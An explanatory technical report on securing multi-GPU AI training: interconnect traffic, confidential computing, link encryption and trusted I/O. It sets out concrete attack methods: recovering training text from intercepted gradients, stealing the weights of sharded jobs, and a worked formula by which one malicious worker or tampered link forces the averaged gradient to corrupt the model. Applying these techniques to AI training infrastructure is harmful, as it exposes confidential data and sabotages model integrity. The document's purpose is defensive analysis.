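# Security risks of multi-GPU training and the protection of GPU interconnect links

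## What does a multi-GPU training job send between chips, and what is confidential computing?

Developers train large AI models on many GPUs. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that carries out thousands of calculations in parallel, and training a language model may occupy eight of them in one server or many thousands across a data centre. Each chip does part of the work, so the chips must exchange intermediate results, in some set-ups hundreds of times a second, over circuit boards, cables and switches. An attacker may be able to copy the model by reading this traffic, or corrupt the model by altering it. Many developers rent their machines, which may give the cloud provider's administrators and software access to the links. Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that aims to protect a customer's data even from the provider. Chip makers first built it into central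 processors and have since extended it to GPUs and some of the links between them.

A model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. In each training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model's layers (the forward pass). The values passed from layer to layer are called activations. The software then compares the model's predictions with the real text and works back through the layers (the backward pass) to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how far and in which direction to move it. An optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights, and it stores running statistics for every weight to do this.

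All of this has to be held in memory. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the amounts for Llama-405B, which has 405 billion weights: about 810 GB for the weights, 1,620 GB for gradients, 4,860 GB for the optimizer and 5,575 GB for activations, nearly 13 TB in total. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists 183 GB of usable memory for the B200, a GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The job would need about seventy B200s just to hold this data.

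### What each kind of parallelism sends

Data parallelism is the simplest way to share the work among eight GPUs in a server. Every GPU holds the whole model, processes different text, and finishes the backward pass with its own gradients. The GPUs must average those gradients before they update any weight, or the eight copies of the model would become different. The gradients are as large as the model, but the GPUs combine them only once per update. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model about the size of GPT-2, with 128 million weights. At two bytes per gradient, each GPU has 256 MB to combine with the others' after processing 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words).

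If the model does not fit on one GPU, the developer has to split it across several. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. The first GPU holds the first few layers and sends its activations to the second, which holds the next few, and so on. The gradients of those activations return in the opposite direction, so each GPU exchanges data only with its neighbours. In the GPT-2-sized example, with a batch of 32 sequences, about 50 MB of activations crosses each boundary between GPUs, and another 50 MB of gradients crosses back.

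Tensor parallelism splits the individual layers across GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial result, which the GPUs must then combine. They do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Avesani and colleagues estimate that the GPUs in the same example again send 50 MB at a time, but now every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. A slow link delays tensor parallelism more than any other form of parallelism, so developers usually keep it within one server.

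Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router network picks a few sub-networks ("experts") to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. The developer spreads the experts over the GPUs. Each GPU sends a token's activations to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, which process them and send back the results. Every GPU therefore sends different data to every other GPU twice per layer in the forward pass. NVIDIA reports that without optimization this exchange can take up to 60% of training time when the experts span several servers.

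Fully sharded data parallelism moves the weights between GPUs during a step, which none of these four methods does in its basic form. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes it as a form of data parallelism that splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer state across all devices, so that no GPU stores the whole model. Before computing a layer, a GPU must therefore fetch the missing pieces of that layer's weights from the others. Over one forward pass, the whole model crosses the links in usable form.

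Large runs combine several of these methods. Jobs that span many servers usually keep tensor parallelism inside each server and extend pipeline and data parallelism across the network between them. According to NVIDIA, that network has a fifth to a tenth of the bandwidth of the links inside a server.

### A ring all-reduce, worked through

A collective is a step in which all the GPUs in a group exchange or combine data. Data parallelism averages gradients with a collective called an all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes an array of numbers and ends up with the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of GPUs gives the average. In a crude implementation, each GPU sends its full array to all the others. With 70 billion gradients at two bytes each, the array is 140 GB, so each of eight GPUs would send 7 × 140 = 980 GB.

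The common way is a ring. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, traced the steps in NCCL, the NVIDIA library that runs collectives on most NVIDIA clusters. Each GPU cuts its 140 GB into eight chunks of 17.5 GB. It sends one chunk to its neighbour on the right, receives a different chunk from the left, adds its own numbers to what came in, and passes the sum along. After seven such sends each GPU holds one chunk that contains all eight contributions. This half of the operation is a reduce-scatter. In the other half, an all-gather, the finished chunks go round the ring unchanged, which takes seven more sends. Each GPU has then sent 14 × 17.5 = 245 GB. For N GPUs and M bytes of data the general formula is

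2 × (N − 1) / N × M

and the factor creeps towards 2 as the ring grows. No cleverer schedule among the GPUs can do better. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates a theorem of Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce at least one participant must send this much.

Letting the switches do some of the adding gets around the theorem. NVIDIA's SHARP technology does this both in network switches and in the switch chips inside a server. This reduces traffic, but it complicates encrypting the links because a switch can only add numbers that it can read.

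The 70-billion-parameter example is slightly idealised. A full training copy of such a model needs about 1.26 TB before activations, based on the bytes per weight in NVIDIA's Llama table, so a real job on eight GPUs would shard it, which increases the traffic. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the factor for an all-gather or a reduce-scatter as (N − 1)/N in the documentation for its own training chips, so each of these operations would send 122.5 GB per GPU here. A sharded job that gathers the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and then reduce-scatters the gradients, sends about 367 GB per GPU per step. Two thirds of that traffic is the model's weights.

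### The links

Training data starts in the server's ordinary memory, next to the CPU. PCIe, the standard bus for connecting devices to a computer, carries the data to the GPU, along with the commands that specify which calculation to run next. Current PCIe (version 6.0, sixteen lanes) has a nominal speed of about 128 GB/s. In some newer designs, such as NVIDIA's GB200, a faster proprietary link between the CPU and GPU carries this traffic instead.

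NVIDIA systems connect GPUs in the same server with NVLink, a proprietary high-speed link, and NVSwitch chips, which link every GPU to every other. Each GPU on the eight-GPU HGX H200 board has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The GB200 NVL72 connects the 72 GPUs in a whole rack the same way, at 1.8 TB/s each. Sending the 245 GB in the example would take at least a quarter of a second at 900 GB/s and about five seconds over a 400-gigabit network port.

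Traffic to another server leaves through a network card. With RDMA (remote direct memory access), the card moves data between the memories of two machines, largely bypassing both CPUs. The network is either InfiniBand or Ethernet with a protocol called RoCE. The card typically sits on PCIe, so a gradient sent to another server crosses PCIe, then the network, then PCIe again. A separate front-end network connects the cluster to storage and carries the training data and the checkpoints, which are periodically saved copies of the model.

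Software chooses the route between GPUs at run time. Hu and colleagues found that NCCL uses NVLink where it exists and PCIe otherwise, but may also pass data between two GPUs through the server's main memory, or out through one network card and back in through another. Between servers, the network card can read GPU memory directly only if the card and GPU share a PCIe switch; otherwise, the data goes through main memory. A customer who wants to know which links need protection therefore has to check the configuration of the actual machine as well as the vendor's diagram.

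### Confidential computing

Stored data and data sent over the internet have long been routinely encrypted, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into many virtual ones, can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, including this decrypted data. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as computation inside a hardware-based environment that protects data in use and that outsiders can check by attestation.

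For cloud customers, that environment is usually a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates. Intel calls its technology for this TDX, and AMD calls its SEV-SNP. The hypervisor still starts the machine and gives it processor time, but it never holds the memory encryption keys. The hardware is also supposed to detect attempts to corrupt the memory or restore its old contents.

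Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* notes that Linux developers traditionally worried about hostile user programs and a limited set of outside attackers on the network or on certain ports. For a confidential VM, they must also guard against the host it runs on. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that the guest must even disable the clock that the host normally supplies.

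During attestation, the hardware signs a report of its identity, firmware and settings with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer compares the report with expected values before sending the machine any secret, such as the key that decrypts the training data.

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A confidential VM removes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the administrators from it. The processor and its firmware remain, as does everything the customer runs inside the VM, including the GPU driver. Using eight GPUs adds eight chips and their firmware to the trusted computing base, plus any switch that handles their data in plaintext.

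A GPU does not join the protected environment automatically. By default, a confidential VM blocks devices from its private memory, so the driver and GPU encrypt data before passing it through a staging buffer, which is shared memory that anyone on the host can read. PCIe protocols known as trusted I/O can replace this step if every component supports them. Traffic between GPUs takes a separate path. For an eight-B200 server, Asad and Grunseid list separate encryption for bulk copies over PCIe, the command channel to each GPU, and NVLink. A customer cannot tell from the label on a cloud instance which of these links are protected. More generally, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that confidential computing is not a single control and that its benefit grows the further a customer integrates it.

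### AES-GCM, tags and counters

NVIDIA encrypts the traffic in and out of its confidential GPUs with AES-GCM under a 256-bit key, which both ends agree on when they set up the session. For each message, the sender runs the algorithm on the plaintext, the key, and a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV). This produces the ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key, and a short authentication tag. The receiver recomputes the tag from the ciphertext it received and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The tag is needed because each bit that an attacker flips in the ciphertext flips the matching bit of the plaintext. Without the tag, an attacker could corrupt gradients without being able to read them, and one who already knew the original values could change them to any others.

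*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls the tag a digital signature, but strictly it is an authentication code. Both ends hold the same key, so either could have produced the tag, and a valid tag proves only that the message came from someone with the key.

The IV is a counter that increases by one with each message, and it must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM encrypts by combining the plaintext with a stream of random-looking bits that depends only on the key and the IV. If the same key and IV are used twice, the stream repeats, and an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel it out and get the difference between the two plaintexts. The repetition also reveals information that helps an attacker forge tags. The practical danger is that a bug or a reset returns the counter to zero while the key stays the same. Running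 out of values is much less of a concern, since a full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second.

The counter also stops replay. Suppose an attacker records message 500, an encrypted block of gradients, and sends it again later. The block's tag was valid when first sent, so without the counter the receiver would accept stale gradients as new. But each end keeps its own count, and the receiver checks the tag using that count rather than a number sent with the message. If the receiver's count is at 731, the old block fails the check and is discarded. The check also fails when a message is missing or arrives out of order.

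Confidential computing is meant to provide confidentiality (secrecy) and integrity (protection against undetected changes), but not availability. The operator can always cut the network or the power, and Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial of service outside what NVIDIA's design defends against. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani and colleagues, likewise lists denial of service against the guest as out of scope for four processor designs, including Intel's and AMD's. This matters more in training than it might elsewhere, because the GPUs advance in lockstep and one that stalls can hold up all the rest. An attacker who tampers with a properly encrypted link should not be able to insert false gradients into the model, but can still halt the job.

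## Why does training on many GPUs carry risks that a single GPU does not?

When a training job fits on one GPU, text, commands and starting weights arrive over PCIe, and checkpoints leave the same way. The activations, gradients and optimizer statistics stay in memory in the same package as the processor. Splitting the job across many GPUs sends this data over links that a single-GPU job never uses, and it lets one corrupted number reach every copy of the model. Multi-GPU jobs also depend on more hardware and tend to run longer, which increases risks that a single-GPU job already has.

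### Data outside the chip package

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the threat model of NVIDIA's confidential computing, in which the attacker controls all the software on the host and can probe the wires. Only the CPU and GPU packages are trusted, so every message that leaves a package needs encryption and an authentication tag. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to NVLink, where an attacker at a switch, or on the wires leading to it, may be able to read or alter what the GPUs send each other. Data inside a package is much harder to reach, because the attacker would have to open the package and probe its internal connections, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

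A single GPU still needs an encrypted PCIe link, since the model and the training data cross it, but that link has only two ends. According to Gu and colleagues, protecting a multi-GPU job requires separate keys for each pair of GPUs. N GPUs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for an eight-GPU server and 2,556 for a 72-GPU rack.

The weights are also exposed far more often. In a single-GPU job, they cross PCIe when the job starts and when it saves a checkpoint. In the sharded 70-billion-parameter job described earlier, all 140 GB of weights cross the links between GPUs on every forward pass, so an eavesdropper who misses them on one pass can capture them on the next.

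Plain data parallelism sends gradients instead of weights, but this may not keep the model secret. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model by training it further on internal documents. An eavesdropper who has the public weights and knows the optimizer's settings can apply each averaged gradient to their own copy. If their arithmetic matches the company's, the copy stays identical to the company's model.

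### More parts to trust

An eight-GPU H100 server has four NVSwitch chips, and every GPU connects to all four. Fabric-management software sets up the switches and decides which GPUs can reach each other. A job that spans servers also uses network cards and network switches. If the links are in plaintext, the trusted computing base includes all of these components. Encryption between the GPUs can remove the switches from it, unless the switches add up gradients.

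The more GPUs a cluster has, the more likely it is that at least one contains a hidden implant. If each GPU independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one, a cluster of 10,000 would have roughly a 63% chance of containing at least one. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant malicious firmware or a backdoor through the supply chain before a device is installed, so that the device sends false messages during training. Firmware bugs, by contrast, are shared by every GPU of the same model running the same firmware, so the number of different kinds of component matters more for them than the number of chips.

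The length of large training runs is a weaker reason to consider multi-GPU training riskier than it seems, because small jobs can also occupy a single GPU for weeks. A run that lasts for weeks does give an attacker time to find a new flaw or tamper with a replacement part. It also lets a saboteur spread a change over thousands of steps and keep the change at each step small. Extra time helps a thief less, since stealing the weights of a sharded job takes only one forward pass and the final weights are the most valuable. Sending 140 GB out of the building over a one-gigabit connection would take about 19 minutes.

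### What changes when the GPUs only run the model

Large models also need several GPUs for inference, when the trained model answers users. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism then send activations derived from users' prompts over the same links. Inference on several GPUs therefore also exposes data outside the package and requires trusting more components.

During inference, the weights normally stay on their GPUs after loading, so an eavesdropper on NVLink sees data derived from prompts and answers, not a direct copy of the model. There are also no gradients to steal. An attacker who alters an activation can spoil an answer, but the next request starts from intact weights. Multi-GPU training, by contrast, transfers the weights repeatedly and can leak information through gradients. An altered gradient also changes the weights themselves, and every later training step builds on that change.

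### Recovering training text from gradients

An attacker who can read unencrypted PCIe traffic can copy the training text directly as it crosses that link, without reconstructing it from gradients. Gradients matter when PCIe is encrypted but the links between GPUs are not, as in the Protected PCIe mode of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

Reconstructing training examples from gradients is called gradient inversion. It works because a gradient contains traces of the input. Take one layer that multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W. X has one row for each token. The gradient for W is

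Xᵀ × G

where G has one row per token and records how the loss would change with the layer's outputs. With a single token, every column of this gradient is a multiple of that token's input vector. In the first layer this vector comes almost directly from the model's embedding table, which lists one vector for each token in the vocabulary. An attacker who has the table can look for the matching entry.

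With several tokens, each column is a mixture of their input vectors, but the attacker can still test which vocabulary entries fit the space that the columns span. This works only while the number of tokens is smaller than the model's hidden dimension, the length of the vector that represents each token. Beyond that point, the columns can span the whole space, so every entry passes the test.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, trace the first attacks to *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, by Zhu, Liu and Han (2019). The early method starts with a random input, computes its gradient, and adjusts the input until that gradient matches the one observed. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) writes the search as

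arg min over B of D(∇L(B), ∇L(B*))

where B is the guess, B* is the real batch, L is the training loss and D measures the distance between the two gradients. The attacker must intercept the gradients and know the model's architecture and weights. This is a demanding assumption in some settings, but in sharded training the same links carry the weights.

This method suits images because an attacker can adjust a pixel slightly, but cannot move part of the way from one word to another. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes an attack called LAMP, which alternated small adjustments with random searches over words and used a second language model to favour plausible text. DAGER, published in 2024, introduced the test of which vocabulary entries fit the gradient.

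Recent attacks recover short texts almost perfectly. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 16-token passages from the gradients of Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They measured success with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in individual tokens and gives 100 for a perfect match. The attack scored 98.8 on a single passage and 92.2 on a batch of eight. Storing the gradients in BF16, a two-byte format common in training, reduced the score for a batch of four only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's score fell to zero.

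Li and Li tried longer texts, mostly film reviews of up to 512 tokens. Their attack assembles candidate sentences from plausible tokens, computes a gradient for each, and picks the few whose gradients add up to the observed total. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, it scored 99.5 on ROUGE-1 for one review. For a batch of eight, it scored 88.4 and DAGER scored 69.3. For sixteen reviews, it scored 76.4 and DAGER scored 31.6 on a stricter measure, which the paper's tables label inconsistently. Li and Li also report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128.

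Fine-tuning often uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA does not prevent leakage either. *MineGrad* (2026) used two users' combined LoRA gradients to recover words from their texts.

Training data is much harder to recover from large batches. The GPT-2-sized job described earlier processes 65,536 tokens before it exchanges gradients, about 85 times as many as the basic test can handle with the smallest GPT-2's hidden dimension of 768. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their attack, and their decoder tests, which resemble ordinary language-model training, stopped at 128 tokens. Li and Li handle larger batches by matching whole gradients, but a batch of 128 reviews is still small compared with a pre-training batch, which can contain millions of tokens. The risk is therefore much better established for fine-tuning on a few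 confidential documents than for pre-training.

In a ring all-reduce, an eavesdropper who taps the links on both sides of a GPU can recover that GPU's own gradient, even though the GPUs average their gradients. Each GPU's first message is a chunk of its own gradient alone, as Lee and colleagues' diagrams show. Its later messages are running sums, so the eavesdropper subtracts what came in from what went out to find what the GPU added. Doing this for every chunk, including the finished one that the GPU sends at the start of the all-gather, recovers the entire gradient apart from rounding errors. If eight GPUs each process one document, repeating this for each GPU yields a separate gradient for each document.

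Activations may be an even easier target than gradients because they keep a separate vector for each token, whereas a gradient sums over all the tokens. If tensor parallelism splits the embedding table across GPUs, the vectors that the GPUs combine at the start of the forward pass are entries from the table. Anyone who intercepts these vectors and has a copy of the table can look up the tokens directly, whatever the batch size.

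### One bad contributor controls the average

Suppose N workers each compute a gradient, g₁ to g_N, and training uses their average. An attacker controls worker N, knows the other gradients, and wants the average to equal some target t. The attacker sends

N × t − (g₁ + … + g_(N−1))

When the system adds this to the honest gradients, they cancel. The total is N × t, and dividing by N gives exactly t.

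For example, suppose eight workers train a single weight, and seven of them report a gradient of 0.1, which adds up to 0.7. The attacker controls the eighth worker, wants an average of −0.5, and so sends 8 × (−0.5) − 0.7 = −4.7. The total is then −4.0 and the average is −0.5, so training moves the weight in the wrong direction. An attacker who does not know the honest gradients can send just N × t, where N is the number of workers and t is the target average. The average is then t + (honest total)/N, and a t of large enough magnitude will outweigh the honest part.

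A worker with a Byzantine fault may send anything at all to the rest of the group. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard et al., 2017) proved that no rule that adds up the workers' gradients with fixed weights, such as averaging, can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Many training programs limit the size of the averaged gradient, a step called clipping, but this shortens a malicious step without changing its direction.

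An attacker who can alter traffic on a link between GPUs can corrupt training without controlling a worker. During the first half of a ring all-reduce, adding an error to a partial sum in transit puts the same error into the final total on every GPU. The replicas still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the change. Altering a finished chunk in the second half is easier to detect, because only the GPUs further along the ring receive the false value and the replicas no longer match.

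Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. The median of the eight numbers in the example is 0.1, however large the attacker's number is. Krum, another such rule, picks a gradient that lies close to many of the others. These rules need an honest majority, and an attacker can still do damage by staying within the normal spread of honest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives an error bound proportional to that spread, so an attacker can deviate further without standing out when workers have very different data. The largest language model in the paper's experiments had 38 million weights.

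Robust rules for combining updates make the most sense when strangers contribute them. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a system that anyone can join. Accepting an oversized update even once can disrupt training, so the system rescales each update before combining them.

Such rules have several drawbacks inside a single cluster. One has been computing time. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) claims to present the first aggregator with strong guarantees whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input. Bandwidth is less of an obstacle, because the GPUs could exchange chunks so that each one sees all eight versions of its own share, takes the median, and passes on the result. This moves the same 245 GB per GPU as the ring all-reduce, but it needs more memory, and the switches can no longer add the gradients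 themselves. Taking the median also discards some of the information in honest gradients at every step, even when nobody is attacking.

The assumption that most workers are honest also fits a cluster poorly. One operator runs all the servers, usually with the same software, so an attacker who gains control of one worker may well control them all. Robust aggregation rules also need several workers doing comparable work. In tensor and pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a different piece of the model, so no other GPU in the group produces results that can be compared with its own.

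Authenticated links handle tampering in transit with fewer side effects, because they reject altered messages and leave correct gradients unchanged. They cannot detect a false gradient from a compromised GPU that holds a valid key.

### Who could attack which link

RAND, a US research institute, published a scale for grading such attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It has five categories:

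1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by leading state-level cyber organisations, with budgets of up to about $10 million.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to about $1 billion.

A system at security level 3 can probably stop attackers in category 3 and below, and the other levels work the same way. The scale rates protection against theft of the weights, not against sabotage.

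The table below applies these categories to five kinds of attacker. The grades are estimates, since RAND did not rate individual GPU links. They apply to systems whose CPU and GPU packages are initially secure and whose links are in plaintext. The host administrator has the powers described in Gu and colleagues' threat model, including flashing a GPU's firmware and using the server's separate management controller.

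| Attacker | PCIe | NVLink and NVSwitch | Network between servers | RAND category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant (another customer of the same cloud) | No direct access if the hypervisor isolates devices properly | No access if the victim has the whole server; on a shared server, depends on how the operator divides the switches | May notice congestion; needs a flaw or misconfiguration to read traffic | 1–3 |
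| Host administrator | Can read and alter data passing through host memory, reassign GPUs and flash firmware | May be able to divert traffic by changing switch settings or firmware | Can copy or alter traffic at network cards and switches | 3 |
| Person with physical access | Can fit a probe between the card and its slot | Can try to tap circuit boards or rack cables, which is difficult at these speeds | Can tap a cable, usually the easiest of the three | 3–4 |
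| Supply-chain attacker | Can plant firmware in a GPU or PCIe switch | Can plant firmware in a GPU or NVSwitch | Can plant firmware in a network card or switch | 4–5 |
| State | All of the above; may compel the operator or a supplier to help | Same | Same | 4–5 |

Encrypting the links would be most effective against the host administrator and the person with a probe, who would then capture only ciphertext. It would also stop an implant in a switch from reading traffic that the switch only forwards. It would not stop an implant in a GPU from reading the data, because the GPU decrypts it to work on it.

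RAND's security levels apply to a whole system, so encrypting the links cannot raise a cluster's level on its own. The same weights are also in checkpoints on storage servers, where an attacker can try to steal them if the links are well protected. *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore recommends confidential computing along with measures such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

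## How does trusted I/O protect the PCIe link, and does it reach the links between GPUs?

By default, no device can read a confidential VM's private memory. Disks and network cards don't need access because software inside the VM can encrypt data before the device stores or carries it. But a GPU needs the plaintext because it has to compute on the data.

NVIDIA's drivers therefore encrypt the data and send it through a staging buffer, and the GPU decrypts it. Trusted I/O would instead let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Chips with the necessary hardware are on sale, but in mid-2026 NVIDIA's driver still used the staging buffer. Neither method protects NVLink, which needs its own keys and encryption.

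### The staging buffer

When a training program copies a batch of text to the GPU, NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the batch and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer. A copy engine, a GPU unit that moves data in and out of the GPU's memory, fetches the ciphertext by DMA (direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the CPU). The copy engine then checks the authentication tag and decrypts the batch into a protected region of the GPU's memory. Results and checkpoints take the same route in reverse.

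The VM and the GPU agree on a master secret at start-up and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on an H100. The eight copy engines use 32 of them, and two processors that handle commands, fault reports and memory wiping use the rest.

In its release notes for driver 580, NVIDIA (2025) warns that an attacker could record ciphertext and try to break a key that stays in use for too long. Protected PCIe mode cannot replace its keys while the VM is running, so a customer who wants new ones has to restart the VM. A training run that lasts for weeks would have to stop and resume from a checkpoint.

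According to the same notes, a program in this mode will crash if it runs out of IVs. NVIDIA describes its IVs as deterministic, which usually means some of the 96 bits identify the sender and the rest count messages. Even a 64-bit counter would last more than 500 years at a billion messages a second, so it is unclear how a customer would reach the limit.

Staging also slows transfers. Normally, the GPU can pull data straight from "pinned" memory, which the operating system has locked in place, with little work from the CPU. In confidential mode, a CPU core has to encrypt the data in software before the GPU can fetch it. Verma and Drean (2026), who work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, measured the effect on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Transfers from pinned memory ran at 4 to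 11 GB/s in confidential mode and 55.7 GB/s without it. Transfers from ordinary, unpinned memory slowed much less, from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s. They suspect that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned route, in which case better software could recover some of the loss.

Less obviously, the software may leave some data unprotected. NVIDIA's older GPU software kept commands, queue pointers and completion signals in memory that the host could read, and NVIDIA has had to protect each one separately. Gu and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the traffic between a confidential VM and an H100, and identified six routes that it took. The drivers encrypted most of the content but left some of the surrounding information in plaintext.

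Commands to the GPU's control processor have encrypted bodies but plaintext headers. Someone on the host can follow the sequence of commands from the headers, and may be able to change the queue pointers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands. Commands that wipe GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, and the signal that reports their completion is neither. If an attacker forged that signal, the driver might treat memory as wiped while it still held data. Gu and colleagues also found that the duration of some transfers reveals their size, and that a visible pointer moves whenever the GPU logs a memory fault.

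None of these findings exposed training text or weights. That data travels through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, and Gu and colleagues could not determine whether this route was safe because the relevant code is closed source. They saw CUDA obtain encryption keys and call a standard encryption library, which suggests it encrypts the data as intended. Their tests used drivers 550 and 570, and NVIDIA may have fixed some of the gaps since they reported them.

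### How a VM admits a GPU

Trusted I/O relies on a trusted component at each end of the PCIe link. The TEE Security Manager (TSM) works on the CPU side, and the Device Security Manager (DSM) is part of the GPU. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the isolated environment in which the VM runs. The host's operating system starts the process and passes messages between the two managers, but it never holds the keys.

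Trusted I/O starts with **SPDM** (Security Protocol and Data Model), which the DSM uses to send the TSM the GPU's certificates and signed measurements of its firmware. The TSM checks them and keeps the evidence for the VM, which makes the final decision on whether to trust the GPU. The TSM and DSM also agree on keys for a secure session, so the host can deliver their later messages but can't read them. NVIDIA's driver already uses SPDM without trusted I/O, to agree on the master secret for the staging buffer, so a data sheet that mentions SPDM does not show that a server has trusted I/O.

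**IDE** (Integrity and Data Encryption) then protects the link. The TSM arranges for matching keys in the CPU's PCIe port and the GPU's port. The hardware in each port encrypts outgoing packets with AES-GCM and attaches authentication tags, so the CPU cores don't have to. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must support passing IDE traffic through. The switch has to read a packet's address to route it, so an eavesdropper can still learn how much data is moving and where.

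A Linux driver on the host could run the same protocol and install the keys itself. According to *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, the request to add this feature to Linux, the TSM is involved only so that it can later certify the device when a confidential VM requests it. If the host installed the keys, it could also keep a copy and decrypt the traffic.

**TDISP** (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how the host assigns the GPU to the VM. Even if the link is encrypted, the host might have configured the GPU unsafely, for instance by changing the addresses at which the GPU's control registers appear. TDISP therefore locks the configuration before the VM inspects it. Otherwise, the host could show the VM a safe configuration and change it afterwards. If the configuration changes while locked, the GPU leaves the trusted state.

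In *coco/TSM*, a set of proposed Linux patches for Arm processors, an administrator inside the customer's VM detaches the GPU's driver and writes to a file called "lock". The VM then verifies the GPU's certificates, measurements and configuration report. Next, the administrator writes to another file, "accept", which puts the GPU into TDISP's running state, and reattaches the driver. The patches allow direct access to private memory only after the verification succeeds.

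The **IOMMU**, a part of the CPU that translates and checks the memory addresses devices use, enforces the decision. Packets from an accepted GPU carry a marker called the T-bit. IDE authenticates this bit along with the rest of the packet, so a switch or another device cannot forge it. The IOMMU lets marked packets reach the private pages that the VM has made available to that GPU and restricts unmarked packets to shared memory.

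The VM's operating system also has to stop using the staging buffer. Linux normally forces every device in a confidential VM to use one, through a mechanism called SWIOTLB. Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* proposed patches for AMD systems that exempt TDISP devices from this requirement and let the memory those devices use stay encrypted. Without such changes, a VM could have an encrypted PCIe link and still send everything through shared memory.

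Direct access would let the driver keep queue headers and completion signals in private memory, which could close several of the gaps that Gu and colleagues found. The driver would still have to move them there, because IDE protects data on the wire but does not stop the host from reading shared memory.

Trusted I/O also adds a security risk. A compromised GPU with direct access can read any private page that the IOMMU allows, which might include passwords or storage keys not meant for the GPU, whereas with a staging buffer it receives only what the driver sends. Software can reduce this risk by giving the GPU access to as few pages as possible.

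### Intel TDX Connect and AMD SEV-TIO

Intel's version of trusted I/O is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both use SPDM, IDE and TDISP to communicate with the device, so one GPU design can work with either. They differ mainly on the CPU side.

| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Security Manager | The TDX module, software that runs on the main CPU in a protected mode | Firmware on a separate security processor |
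| How Linux communicates with it | Through a virtual device, because the module has no hardware device of its own | Through the security processor's PCI device |
| Control of access to private memory | The TDX module manages the address translations, and the IOMMU enforces them | The IOMMU checks a Secure Device Table, which records each device's security attributes |

*coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026) added the virtual device for Intel systems. An earlier version of the patch, with the same title, lists other uses for the device, including reporting the TDX module's version and updating the module while the server is running. Such an update changes part of the customer's trusted computing base, so the version checked at the start of a long training run may not be the one running at the end.

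### What worked in late 2026

Intel and AMD published specifications for their designs in 2023. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, but it did not expect operating systems and devices to be ready until later in 2025. In October 2026, it announced that it would concentrate on TDX and drop SGX, an older technology that protects part of an application, after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* describes trusted I/O in its headline as an addition accompanying this change, which suggests that Intel still had work to do on it.

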